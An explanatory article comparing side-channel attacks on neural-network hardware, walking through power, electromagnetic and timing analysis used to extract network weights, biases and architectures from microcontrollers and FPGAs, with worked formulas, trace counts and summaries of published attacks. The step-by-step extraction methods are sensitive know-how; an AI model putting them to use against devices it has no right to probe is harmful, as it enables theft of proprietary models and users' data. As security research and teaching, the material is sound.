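# Side-channel attacks on deep learning hardware: FPGAs and GPUs compared

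## Neural networks, the chips that run them, and what those chips leak

A side-channel attack recovers secret information from the physical by-products of a computation, such as the power a chip draws, the electromagnetic field around it or the time the computation takes. Cryptographers developed these attacks in the 1990s on smart cards and other chips that hold secret keys. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun reported in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999) that they had extracted keys from almost 50 different products. Since about 2018, researchers have used the same methods on chips that run neural networks, where the secrets are the network's design, the numbers it learned in training and its users' data. A company that sells a camera or scanner with a network inside gives buyers physical access to the hardware. In *SoK*, a survey of such attacks, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) give the example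 of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine and steals the network from the chip's emissions.

How well this works depends heavily on the kind of chip, because different chips do the same arithmetic in very different ways.

### The arithmetic of a network

At the level of the hardware, a neural network is a very long series of multiplications and additions. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs x by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products, adds another stored number, the bias, and puts the total through a simple non-linear function f, the activation function:

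y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

ReLU, a widely used activation function, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. A chip usually builds the total one product at a time, so it briefly holds a running total, called the partial sum, after each step. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same during inference while the inputs change from run to run. A cipher similarly encrypts many messages under one key, which is why attacks developed against ciphers carry over to neural networks.

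In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), each neuron receives every output of the previous layer, each multiplied by its own weight. A convolutional neural network (CNN), the usual choice for images, slides small sets of weights, called kernels, across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. The two designs therefore differ in how often they reuse a weight, which matters to an observer. A 3×3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time over a 28×28 image covers 676 positions, so a single inference uses each of its nine weights 676 times, for 6,084 multiplications in total. An MLP neuron that takes the same image as input has 784 weights and uses each of them once.

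The weights and activations of a binarized neural network (BNN) take only two values, +1 and −1. If the chip stores +1 as 1 and −1 as 0, it can multiply two values with a single XNOR, a logic operation that outputs 1 when its inputs match. It can then compute the weighted sum by counting ones. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, note that binarization saves a lot of storage and computation but reduces accuracy somewhat.

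Quantizing weights to 8-bit integers is less drastic than binarizing them. Training normally produces 32-bit floating-point weights. An engineer picks a scale, say 1/127 for weights between −1 and 1, then divides each weight by it and stores the nearest integer. A weight of 0.3 is stored as 38, which represents about 0.2992. The chip can then use small integer multipliers. The format also determines how many values an attacker who guesses weights one at a time must consider: two for a binarized weight, 256 for an 8-bit integer, and about 4.3 billion for a 32-bit floating-point number, unless the attacker can guess parts of the number separately.

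Some of the apparent differences between chips may come from the number formats used on them. In the attacks that Horváth and colleagues collected, the weights recovered from FPGAs are mostly single bits or 8-bit integers, while those from general-purpose processors are 32-bit floating-point numbers and the GPU entry concerns 16-bit ones.

### One at a time, in a fixed circuit, or under a scheduler

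A microcontroller is a small processor with its own memory, like the chip in a fitness tracker. It executes instructions one at a time, fetching a weight, fetching an input, multiplying them, and adding the result to a partial sum. Only one partial sum changes at a time, so a recording of the chip's power consumption follows the program step by step.

An FPGA is a chip whose logic circuits the user can configure after manufacture. It contains an array of configurable logic blocks, blocks of memory and ready-made arithmetic units, often with an ordinary processor alongside. To run a network on it, a designer lays out many multipliers and adders that share a clock. One common layout is the systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass data to their neighbours at each clock cycle. Many partial sums change at once, but the wiring is fixed, and in a simple design a given weight meets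 a given input in the same unit on the same clock cycle in every run. An attacker who knows the design, which is often secret, can therefore still know where and when to look.

A GPU runs the same instruction on many data items at once. The host processor copies the inputs into the GPU's memory, launches a program there and copies the results back. The program runs as many threads, each doing a share of the multiplications, and a hardware scheduler selects at run time which groups of threads go next. So the attacker faces many simultaneous operations and some uncertainty about their timing. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, list compiler optimizations and hardware scheduling among the reasons traces from deep learning workloads are noisy and hard to predict. Newer GPUs add units for matrix arithmetic, called Tensor Cores. *Kraken* (2026), a paper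 on attacking them, reports that their greater parallelism adds still more noise, which obscures the contribution of a single thread.

Most research on attacks and defences concerns chips that compute serially, which are the easier case. *SoK*, a survey by Potluri and Koushanfar that sorts the field by hardware, puts the share at about 64% of papers. Parallel accelerators, however, dominate the products that companies now sell for running neural networks.

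### Why power draw depends on data

When a transistor switches, charge moves onto or off its gate and current flows through the silicon, which consumes power and produces electromagnetic radiation. The power a chip draws in a clock cycle therefore depends on how many of its bits change, which in turn depends on the data it is processing.

Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model* (2004), put this into a formula that remains a common starting point:

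W = a · H(D ⊕ R) + b

R is the value that a register or a set of wires held before, and D is the value that replaces it. D ⊕ R has a one wherever the two differ, and H counts the ones, so H(D ⊕ R) is the number of bits that flip, called the Hamming distance. For example, if 10110010 replaces 10010110, two bits flip. The constant a converts flips into power, and b accounts for everything else on the chip, including noise. On some microcontrollers, the hardware clears the data bus to zero before each transfer. R is then zero, and H(D ⊕ R) is the number of ones in D, called its Hamming weight, which is four for 10110010.

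A rule of this kind is called a leakage model. It predicts which values should draw more power than others, but not how much power each will draw. It is crude because it assumes that flipping any bit, in either direction, takes the same power. Even so, Brier and colleagues report that correlations between predicted and measured power often ranged from 60% to more than 90% on the secure chips they examined.

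They also derived that if m independent bits switch together and the attacker can predict only l of them, the correlation is multiplied by √(l/m). Predicting four bits of a 32-bit word should therefore divide the correlation by √8, to about 26%; they measured 20%. If the rule holds for an accelerator with 64 identical multipliers, of which the attacker can model one, the correlation falls to an eighth. Because noise averages out only with the square root of the number of traces, the attacker then needs about 64 times as many. This is a rough guide at best, since real multipliers do not switch independently, and the rule overstates the loss where other noise is already much larger than the signal.

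The electromagnetic leakage comes from the same currents. Peeters, Standaert and Quisquater, in *Power and Electromagnetic Analysis*, date its use against cryptographic chips to 2001 and note that attackers usually model it, like power consumption, by counting bit transitions. To measure power, an attacker typically puts a small resistor in the supply line and measures the voltage across it. Electromagnetic emission is picked up with an antenna, close to the chip or from some distance. A recording of either kind is called a trace, and one millisecond sampled five million times a second gives a trace of 5,000 numbers.

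### Reading traces and testing guesses

Simple power analysis (SPA) means reading operations from the visible shape of one or a few power traces. Kocher and colleagues could see all 16 rounds of the DES cipher in a single trace from a smart card. An observer can often distinguish a neural network's layers on a microcontroller in much the same way, and even its activation functions, since some take longer than others. FPGAs and GPUs do so much at once that, according to Horváth and colleagues, even counting the layers is often impossible.

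Differential power analysis (DPA) detects effects too small to see in a single power trace. Kocher and colleagues recorded power traces of many DES operations under one key, then guessed six bits of that key. From the guess, they computed the value of one bit inside the cipher for each operation. They sorted the traces into two sets by that computed bit and subtracted one set's average from the other's. If the guess is wrong, the sorting is close to random and the difference tends towards zero as traces accumulate, but if it is right, a spike remains at the moments when the chip handled the bit. In one of their measurements the spike was about 40 microamperes, several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that point. Because the method guesses six bits at a time, covering all eight groups takes 8 × 64 = 512 guesses, whereas trying all 48 bits together would take 2⁴⁸.

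Brier and colleagues showed that in the original version of DPA, some wrong guesses predict the chosen bit correctly in 56 cases out of 64, which produces "ghost peaks" that can be taller than the true one. Their remedy, correlation power analysis (CPA), predicts the Hamming distance for the whole word the chip handles and ranks the guesses by how well the predictions correlate with the measured power. Correlation electromagnetic analysis (CEMA) does the same with measured electromagnetic emission. Both belong to the DPA family, and papers on neural networks commonly use "DPA" for all of them.

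A template attack moves work into a profiling stage before the attack itself. The attacker takes a device identical to the target, programs it at will and records the signal for each candidate value, typically a thousand times, to estimate the average signal and the pattern of noise around it. These estimates form the value's template. A single trace from the target can then be enough, since the attacker only has to find the template that fits it best. Chari, Rao and Rohatgi introduced the method in *Template Attacks* (2002) and used it on an implementation of the cipher RC4 that gave an attacker only one usable trace, too little for DPA. The method depends heavily on the two devices being identical. Choudary and Kuhn warn in *Template Attacks on Different Devices* (2014) that experimenters who profile and attack the same device can miss problems that appear when the devices differ.

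Leakage assessment has a more modest aim: to find out whether a chip leaks at all, without recovering anything. The usual procedure comes from Goodwill, Jun and colleagues, in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, a paper for a 2011 workshop of NIST, the US standards agency. It later took the name Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), and according to the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen the international testing standard ISO 17825 builds on it. In its best-known form the tester records one set of traces, A, while the chip processes the same fixed input over and over, and another set, B, while the inputs vary. For every instant in the traces the tester then computes

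t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(S_A²/N_A + S_B²/N_B)

where S is the standard deviation and N the number of traces in each set. The device fails if t lies beyond 4.5 in either direction, provided that the same thing happens at the same instant, and with the same sign, in a second independent batch of traces.

Goodwill and colleagues applied this test to three implementations of the cipher AES. Software on a smart card failed after four minutes of recording at 12 traces a second (roughly 2,900 traces), with t reaching 74.9. An unprotected FPGA circuit failed after 50 minutes at 20 traces a second (roughly 60,000 traces). This difference is an early sign that parallel circuits are harder to read, though it comes from only two devices and neither ran a neural network. A protected FPGA circuit passed after three hours. A failure means that the traces reveal something about the data, but it doesn't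 establish whether anyone could use them to recover a key or a weight.

### What attackers want and what they start with

Attacks on networks have one of three goals. Architecture extraction recovers the number, type and size of the layers, parameter extraction recovers the weights and biases, and input recovery recovers the data someone gave the network, such as a medical image. Every parameter-extraction attack that Horváth and colleagues found either recovers the architecture first or assumes that the attacker already knows it. An architecture can also be useful on its own, because many products reuse public designs and an attacker can try the weights published with them.

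Researchers describe the attacker's starting knowledge as black-box, gray-box or white-box. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the network's internals but, in Méndez Real and Salvador's definition, can feed it chosen inputs and see the outputs, as someone who has bought the device could. A gray-box attacker knows part of the network, often the architecture, and a white-box attacker knows all of it. White-box knowledge is the usual assumption for input recovery, where the network may be public and the secret is the input, such as a patient's scan. For parameter extraction, the attacker has to know the inputs exactly to compute what a guessed weight would have produced.

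The access an attacker needs also varies. Most attacks require someone physically near the chip with a probe or a resistor. Remote attacks use software to read power sensors built into the system, or place the attacker's own measuring circuit on an FPGA shared with the victim. Some attacks require an identical device for profiling, which is easy to get for a consumer product and much harder for a custom chip. In all of these cases the attacker only observes the device in normal use, which can include feeding it ordinary inputs. Disturbing its voltage or clock to cause errors belongs to a different family of attacks.

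### How a weight differs from a key

An AES key is 128 to 256 bits long, and the attacker needs all of them. A network may hold millions or billions of parameters, as Mohammadi and colleagues point out, many of them stored as floating-point numbers. An attack that convincingly recovers one weight has therefore recovered only a tiny fraction of the network's parameters.

Nearly correct guesses are also easier to rule out when attacking a cipher than when attacking a neural network. Designers build ciphers so that a small change in the key soon changes everything downstream, and Chari and colleagues relied on this to discard guesses that were nearly right. In a network, multiplying by a slightly wrong weight gives only a slightly wrong product, and Horváth and colleagues note that several candidate weights can even lead to the same predicted power.

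A wrong guess close to the true weight is hard to reject, but it may do little harm to the copy. A network with slightly wrong weights usually still works, whereas one wrong bit makes a cryptographic key useless. Potluri and Koushanfar therefore separate exact extraction from approximate extraction. They divide approximate extraction further, according to whether the copy does well on the original data or matches the target's predictions on any input. In the first attack of this kind on microcontrollers, summarised by Méndez Real and Salvador, the recovered weights were off from about the third decimal place. The copied MLP lost about 0.01% in accuracy, and a larger CNN lost 0.36%. It is less clear how much error networks can tolerate in general, because errors in one layer pass into the next. In simulations by Horváth and colleagues, the deeper of three image classifiers lost accuracy faster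 as the error in the copied weights grew.

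## How differential power analysis recovers a weight

DPA recovers a neural network's weights one at a time, using traces recorded while the network processes inputs the attacker knows. Horváth and colleagues found some form of DPA in every parameter-extraction attack they surveyed, regardless of the chip.

### One weight, then the next

After j multiplications, a neuron's partial sum is

c_j = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_jx_j

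The attack starts with w₁. Suppose the attacker has recorded 1,000 runs with different inputs and noted the value of x₁ in each. They guess a value g for w₁ and compute c₁ = g·x₁ for each run. A leakage model turns each result into a prediction h, which is either the Hamming weight of c₁ or its Hamming distance from the register's previous value.

The attacker now takes one instant, the same in every trace, and compares the 1,000 predictions with the 1,000 measurements t at that instant. The usual yardstick is the Pearson correlation:

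ρ = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² )

Here i indexes the traces, and h̄ and t̄ are averages. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is close to 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the measurements. Adding a constant to every measurement, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change it. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know how much power a single bit flip uses or how much the rest of the chip draws on average.

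Attackers rarely know exactly when the chip handles c₁, so they calculate the correlation for every instant in the trace. This gives each guess a curve of correlations over time, and the guess's score is the height of the tallest peak. The guess with the highest score becomes the estimate of w₁.

The next partial sum, c₂ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, contains only one unknown, w₂. The attacker computes w₁x₁ + g·x₂ for each guess g, ranks the guesses again, and continues until they have all the neuron's weights. If they also have the bias, they can calculate the neuron's output. The outputs of a whole layer then serve as the known inputs to the next one. The attacker can reuse the same traces for every weight, as long as each trace covers the entire run.

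### Guesses that tie

Some wrong guesses fit the recordings exactly as well as the right one. Suppose the input takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 5 over four runs, and the attacker is considering 3, 6 and 5 as guesses for the weight.

| Guess | Products | Ones in each product | 7 plus each product | Bits that flip when this replaces 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 15 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 10, 13, 16, 22 | 3, 2, 4, 2 |
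| 6 | 6, 12, 18, 30 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 13, 19, 25, 37 | 2, 2, 4, 2 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 15, 25 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 12, 17, 22, 32 | 3, 3, 2, 4 |

If the chip's power follows the Hamming weight of the product, the guesses 3 and 6 give the same four predictions, so an attacker cannot tell them apart by collecting more traces. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left and adds a zero at the end, which leaves the number of ones unchanged. The guesses 12 and 24 would tie with them for the same reason. The guess 5 gives different predictions, and if the true weight is 3 and the measurements contain no noise, its correlation is about 0.17, compared with 1 for the guesses 3 and 6.

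Suppose a register already holds 7 and the chip overwrites it with 7 plus the product. If power follows the Hamming distance, the predictions for 3 and 6 differ in the first run, where three bits flip for one guess and two for the other. The correlation is still 1 for the true weight but falls to 0.87 for the guess 6. Horváth and colleagues give a similar reason for using the Hamming distance when the chip updates a partial sum. They say that multiplication and addition are linear, so many candidates lead to the same Hamming weight.

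The two guesses can be told apart largely because the 7 stays the same when the guess doubles. Even the Hamming weights of the sums would separate them (2, 3, 1, 3 for the guess 3, and 3 every time for the guess 6). When the register starts at zero, the attacker has no such constant to help recover a neuron's first weight. If the inputs and weights are positive integers, doubling every weight also doubles every partial sum and leaves all the Hamming distances unchanged. The attacker then needs a bias, or a limit on how large a weight can be, to tell the guesses apart.

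### Counting the guesses

Testing all 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit floating-point weight is impractical when there are many weights, so attackers usually narrow the range and accept limited precision. If the weights lie in a range of width L and the attacker tests values a step p apart, there are N = L/p guesses. For example, a range from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.01 gives 400 guesses.

A 3×3 kernel has nine weights. Testing them one after another takes 9 × 400 = 3,600 guesses, while testing all combinations would take 400⁹, or about 2.6 × 10²³. The sequential attack is possible because each partial sum adds only one unknown to the weights the attacker has already recovered, so the number of guesses grows in proportion to the number of weights. However, the attacker has to get the early weights nearly right, since every later prediction depends on them.

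Floating-point numbers allow another shortcut, because the attacker can guess their parts separately. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight bits for the exponent, which sets the scale as a power of two, and 23 bits for the mantissa, which holds the digits. When a chip multiplies two of these numbers, it combines the signs, adds the exponents and multiplies the mantissas, with a small correction if the result overflows. An attacker who tests only the seven leading bits of the mantissa has 128 values to try, and the resulting error is less than 1%.

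The format also creates ties between the weights w and −w, whose products differ only in the sign bit. If all the inputs are positive, the predicted Hamming weight for one is always one higher than for the other, and correlation ignores a constant difference. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so beyond the first layer of a ReLU network the product alone can't reveal a weight's sign. The partial sum can reveal it, because adding and subtracting the same amount usually give different results.

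Rounding is harder to get around. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers widen as the numbers grow. In the 16-bit format, the gap is about 0.001 between 1 and 2, but 0.008 between 8 and 16. Suppose the partial sum is 8 and the next input is 1. A weight of 0.001 and a weight of 0.003 both leave the partial sum at 8 after rounding, so there is no difference to measure. An attacker can tell the two weights apart only in runs where the input is larger or the partial sum smaller. Such collisions are common in long sums, and Qaiss and colleagues conclude that they often leave no single correct guess. They also found that the Hamming distance suits floating-point networks better than the Hamming weight does.

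### Counting the traces

Suppose the right guess has a true correlation of ρ with the measurements, and a wrong guess has none. With n traces, each measured correlation scatters around its true value by about 1/√n, so the difference between the two scatters by about √(2/n). For 99.99% confidence that the right guess comes out on top, ρ has to be at least 3.72 times that scatter. Solving for n gives

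n ≈ 28 / ρ²

This rule of thumb comes from *Power Analysis Attacks* (2007), the standard textbook by Mangard, Oswald and Popp, and holds for correlations up to about 0.2. A correlation of 0.1 requires 2,800 traces, 0.01 requires 280,000 and 0.001 requires 28 million. Goodwill and colleagues recorded 20 traces a second from their unprotected FPGA. At that speed, recording takes a little over two minutes, almost four hours and 16 days, respectively.

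The rule is optimistic for neural networks, because it assumes that the wrong guess predicts nothing. That is roughly true of a wrong cipher key, but a weight of 0.52 predicts nearly the same power as a weight of 0.51. If the predictions of the two guesses correlate with each other by r, the same reasoning gives about

n ≈ 28 / ((1 − r) · ρ²)

for small ρ. With ρ at 0.1 and r at 0.95, the attacker needs 56,000 traces instead of 2,800. Finer steps make this worse, since they bring neighbouring guesses closer together.

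Recovering weights can take many traces even without noise. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who reads the exact Hamming weight or distance. This attacker needed fewer than ten traces to recover an AES key, but could need more than 150,000 to recover the weights of even a simple network. The simulations suggest that the data, as well as rounding, is a cause. A network trained to sort images discards most of what distinguishes one image from another, so the values inside it vary less and less from run to run. An attacker needs that variation to tell one guess from another.

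Convolution can reduce the number of runs an attacker needs because it reuses each weight, and each use is another chance to measure it. The kernel in the previous section's example uses each weight 676 times per run. If every use leaked equally and the attacker could find each one in the trace, 280,000 measurements would take only about 410 runs.

### On a chip that multiplies one pair at a time

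This attack is easiest on microcontrollers. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) attacked networks on the ATmega328P, an 8-bit chip found on the Arduino Uno hobbyist board, and on a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. They opened the chip package to get a cleaner signal. Because they recorded electromagnetic emission, their method is CEMA in the narrower terminology. Their attacker doesn't know the architecture but can feed the network random inputs.

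The attack used the Hamming weight as its leakage model because a microcontroller sets its data bus to zero before each instruction. It targeted the single product x·w, not the partial sum, at the moment the chip writes the product back to memory. This write helps the attacker a great deal on the 8-bit chip, because a 32-bit product must cross the 8-bit bus as four bytes at four different moments, and the attacker can work on each byte separately.

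To find the mantissa, Batina and colleagues assumed that weights lie between −5 and 5 and tested values 0.01 apart. The sign doesn't affect the mantissa, so they needed only 500 guesses. They used 1,000 traces for each experiment. They then recovered the sign and exponent in the same way. In a second version, they guessed only the mantissa's seven leading bits. For a weight of 0.89, a wrong guess scored higher than the right one, but it corresponded to 0.890625, which was close enough for them to count it as a success. They argued that weights can be easier to attack than keys because an approximate value is still useful.

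That appears to contradict Qaiss and colleagues, who describe extracting weights as "harder than you think" in their subtitle. They disagree partly about what counts as success. Batina and colleagues wanted a working copy, and Qaiss and colleagues confirm that recovering an approximate copy takes orders of magnitude fewer traces than recovering the exact weights.

*CSI NN* also shows how an attacker can recover the architecture on a serial chip. A neuron appears in the trace as a row of multiplications followed by an activation function, and the time taken varies widely between functions. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds, tanh 52 to 211, sigmoid 152 to 222, and softmax, commonly used in the last layer, 724 to 877. The boundaries between layers are hard to see, so Batina and colleagues used DPA to find them. They attacked each new neuron twice, first assuming that it receives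 the same inputs as the neurons before it, then assuming that it receives those neurons' outputs. The wrong assumption produces lower correlations.

The 32-bit Cortex-M3 gives a weaker signal relative to the noise, and recovering a weight took about twice as many traces, or roughly 20 seconds of extra recording. On this chip Batina and colleagues copied three larger networks, including the MLP and the CNN whose small losses of accuracy the previous section gave:

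| Network | Task | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons | Analysing traces from a cipher | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| MLP, four hidden layers of 200 neurons | Recognising handwritten digits | 98.16% | 98.15% |
| CNN, seven layers, 8-bit weights | Classifying small colour photographs | 78.47% | 78.11% |

The recovered weights of the digit recogniser were off by 0.0025 on average. The recogniser takes 28×28-pixel images and has about 279,000 weights, and the attack has to rank guesses separately for each one.

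When Batina and colleagues targeted the full product in the CNN, the correlation was about 0.1 and they needed around 50,000 traces to single out the correct weight, about 18 times as many as the rule of thumb, 28/ρ², predicts. When they targeted the product after the chip had shortened it to eight bits, the correlation rose to about 0.34 and 10,000 traces were enough, but the rule predicts about 240. A likely reason for both gaps is that neighbouring guesses are very similar. Shortening the product probably makes them even more alike, which would explain why the second gap is larger.

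Later researchers have been cautious about the broader claim in *CSI NN* that the attack scales linearly and has no limit on the number of layers. Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters*, point out that *CSI NN* never mentions how to recover biases, gives little detail on getting from one weight to a complete deep network, and was published without its code. Qaiss and colleagues count it among the attacks that recovered only a few weights, from the early layers of small models. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracies in the table, which are for complete networks. The evidence for recovering a single weight on a microcontroller is strong, since it includes plots in which the right guess separates from the wrong ones, but the evidence for recovering whole networks rests largely on those final accuracies.

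### All 32 bits of a weight

A precision of 0.01 may be enough to copy a network's accuracy. Joud and colleagues tried the harder task of recovering an MLP's weights as exactly as the 32-bit format stores them, so that the copy would reproduce the original's behaviour, including its mistakes. They attacked the Cortex-M7, a faster microcontroller whose 2 megabytes of program memory can hold a compact image classifier. It has a floating-point unit, a circuit that performs floating-point arithmetic in a single clock cycle, whereas the ATmega328P and the Cortex-M3 do this arithmetic in software over many cycles.

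Joud and colleagues left the chip in its package, so their measurements were in that respect more realistic than those for *CSI NN*. They made the attack easier in other ways. They ran every program 50 times and averaged the recordings, which reduces random noise about sevenfold. They also wrote the network's code themselves and switched off the compiler's optimizations, so that the chip stored the result of every multiplication in memory. An optimized program could keep some of those results inside the processor.

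The attacker in this study also knows much more. They know the architecture, the activation function and the number format, and can send the network any ordinary floating-point inputs. They own an identical device, which they can use to find out when each multiplication happens. They don't need to see the network's outputs.

With these advantages, the method can reduce the error in a weight's size to the format's rounding error. Joud and colleagues reached that precision with an iterative search, which they tested in simulation and on traces from the chip. They caution that this isn't the same as recovering a network. The multiplication reveals only a weight's absolute value, so the attacker must find its sign separately. Joud and colleagues also left the bias as an open problem, which is serious because without the bias the attacker can't calculate the neuron's output, needed as an input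 to the next layer.

### Weights from timing alone

In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) recovered both weights and biases without a leakage model. They used power traces mainly to see when each operation began and ended. Their attack, which combines timing analysis with SPA, shows how much an attacker can learn from a simple processor without DPA. They tested it on the ATmega328P, an ARM Cortex-M0+ and a RISC-V chip of their own design, none of which has a floating-point unit.

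On the ATmega328P, the time a floating-point multiplication takes depends on the mantissas of the two numbers but not on their exponents. Maji and colleagues timed multiplications of 128 weight mantissas by 128 input mantissas each, and found that every weight mantissa produced its own pattern of times. To identify an unknown weight's mantissa, they timed the weight's multiplication by a series of known inputs and looked for the closest match among the patterns they had already measured.

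To recover the exponents and the bias, the attacker uses the timing of ReLU, which on this chip finishes sooner when its input is positive. The attacker sets all but one of a neuron's inputs to zero and raises the remaining one step by step from 0 to 255. When the neuron's total changes sign, ReLU's running time changes. In the paper's example, the weight is 0.2598 and the bias is −50.9, so the change comes at an input of 196. The attacker learns from this that the bias is about −196 times the weight. Comparing these crossing points for different inputs gives the relative sizes of the weights. If raising one input alone never changes the sign, the attacker holds a second input at 255 and tries again.

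This leaves a common factor unknown. In the example, all the recovered weights and the bias are four times too large. According to Maji and colleagues, this doesn't matter for a classifier, because its answer depends only on which output is largest.

Integer weights are easier to recover, because few combinations of weights and bias fit the crossing points. For a neuron with a bias of 108 and weights of −1, −3, −6, −7 and −8, the sign changes at inputs of 108, 36, 18, 16 and 14, and no other bias could produce all five. In a network with binary weights, multiplying by −1 takes longer than multiplying by +1, so a single run reveals all of a neuron's weights. Maji and colleagues tested the attack on floating-point, fixed-point and binary versions of a two-layer perceptron that recognises handwritten digits. They recovered the floating-point weights and biases with errors below 1%, and the others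 exactly.

Maji and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knows the architecture and can tell which operation is which, and they kept the chip's other circuits idle during the measurements. Their method also depends entirely on operations whose duration varies with the data. On the Cortex-M7 in Joud and colleagues' study, the floating-point unit and a ReLU routine that always takes the same time remove the two leaks the method relies on. Correlation still works there because the data still affect the power draw, even if they no longer affect the timing. Maji and colleagues also warn that making the timing constant leaves a chip open to statistical attacks.

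### Larger networks, and work since 2024

A newer approach combines side channels with cryptanalysis, here meaning mathematical attacks that use only a network's inputs and outputs. The mathematical attacks look for the inputs at which a ReLU neuron switches between zero and a positive output, since a ReLU network is linear between them. They need very precise arithmetic, usually 64-bit, and have so far worked mainly on small or simple networks. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses side-channel measurements to split a larger network into linear parts that the mathematical attack can handle one by one. The attacker needs to see only the class the network predicts (the "hard label").

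The abstract, published in the news of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2024), reports tests of several architectures on a microcontroller. One was an MLP with 1.7 million parameters, about six times as many as the digit recogniser in *CSI NN*. The abstract describes the copies as high-fidelity, meaning their predictions closely match the original's. As in *Leaky Nets*, the side channel may be most useful for revealing the inner workings of ReLU, from which the weights can be recovered with ordinary algebra.

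The outlook in 2026 is less favourable for attacks that rely on correlation alone. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth and complexity from an edge device such as a microcontroller. Their own results come from simulation. But because the simulated attacker sees the leakage without noise, the difficulties they found with rounding and unvarying data should apply to a microcontroller that runs the same floating-point network, however good the measurements are.

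### Why microcontrollers are a special case

The basic procedure of known inputs, guesses, predictions and correlation works on any chip, but several of the conditions that make it easy on a microcontroller do not hold on every chip.

The attack depends most on operations running one at a time. When a microcontroller stores a product, most of the change in its power draw at that instant comes from that one number, because no parallel multipliers add noise.

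Data width also affects how many traces an attack needs. An 8-bit chip moves a 32-bit product in four pieces, whereas wider hardware moves it all at once. Under Brier and colleagues' formula, an attacker who can predict only eight of 32 bits that switch together gets half the correlation and needs four times as many traces. This may partly explain why the Cortex-M3 was harder to attack than the ATmega328P, even though both are serial.

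An FPGA also lacks the cleared bus, so the attacker has to use the Hamming distance and therefore needs to know what a register held one step earlier. On a microcontroller this depends largely on the order of the program's instructions, but on an FPGA it depends on the circuit, which may pass a partial sum straight to a neighbouring unit in a systolic array or merge it with others in a tree of adders. *CSI NN* targeted a single product on its way to memory, and on an FPGA that product may never appear by itself. Timing attacks are also less effective, because a hardware multiplier normally takes the same number of clock cycles whatever the data.

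Batina and colleagues expected that their method could be "directly adapted" to FPGAs and GPUs, since researchers already had suitable leakage models for both. But a leakage model only specifies how to count the bits, so the attacker still has to work out which two values to compare. Two of the FPGA attacks in Horváth and colleagues' survey assume that the attacker knows the hardware design, an assumption that none of the attacks on ordinary processors needed.

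## Attacks on FPGA accelerators

On an FPGA, the attacker looks for a register, a small store in the circuit that takes in a new value at each clock tick. Registers hold the partial sums. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) point out in *MaskedNet* that registers use a lot of power compared with the logic between them. How the designer connected the adders and multipliers determines whether an attacker can calculate a register's old and new contents from a guess, and how much else on the chip is active when the contents change.

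### Adder trees and binary weights

Dubey and colleagues attacked a BNN that recognises handwritten digits, running on a SAKURA-X test board with a Kintex-7 FPGA. The network has three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and about 2.9 million weights. Each weight is +1 or −1, so the circuit only has to add or subtract each input. In the first layer, it negates every pixel whose weight is −1 and sends all 784 pixels into an adder tree, which sums them in pairs over ten stages until one total remains. Registers between the stages let the circuit start on a new neuron before it has finished the earlier ones. One image takes about 3,000 clock cycles, or roughly one per hidden neuron.

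A register after the second stage holds

±x₁ ± x₂ ± x₃ ± x₄

where the four signs are the four weights, so there are 16 guesses. One stage later the sum covers eight pixels and there are 256 guesses, and after that 65,536. The attack is therefore cheapest early in the tree.

The Hamming distance also depends on the sum that the register held one clock cycle earlier, which normally belongs to the previous neuron. An attacker who starts with the first neuron and works through the neurons in order always knows the earlier weights. Dubey and colleagues wrote a simulator that tracks every register's contents from cycle to cycle and counts the bits that flip. The circuit adds the bias after the last stage, where the attacker can guess it in the same way. The attacker must know the inputs, the network's structure and the details of the circuit, but doesn't need to see the outputs.

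The correct guess passed the threshold for 99.99% confidence after about 45,000 traces. The wrong guess with all four signs reversed also showed a correlation. Changing the sign of a binary number inverts most of its bits, so if the old and new sums both change sign, roughly the same number of bits flip between them. The other 14 guesses showed no correlation.

The figure of 45,000 traces is consistent with the size of the circuit. With that many traces, the 99.99% threshold is a correlation of about 0.018. The tree has nearly 800 registers. If they all switched independently and drew similar power, the correlation for one register would be about 0.035 by Brier and colleagues' formula, before other noise reduced it. The abstract of *MaskedNet* gives a much lower figure of 200 traces. An attack with so few traces would need a correlation of about 0.27, which is hard to reconcile with a tree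 of this size unless the attacker models many registers at once.

The 99.99% in *MaskedNet* is the statistical confidence in a guess, though Horváth and colleagues cite it as the accuracy of the extracted weights. Dubey and colleagues show the result for one group of four weights and argue that an attacker can reuse the same traces for the other weights.

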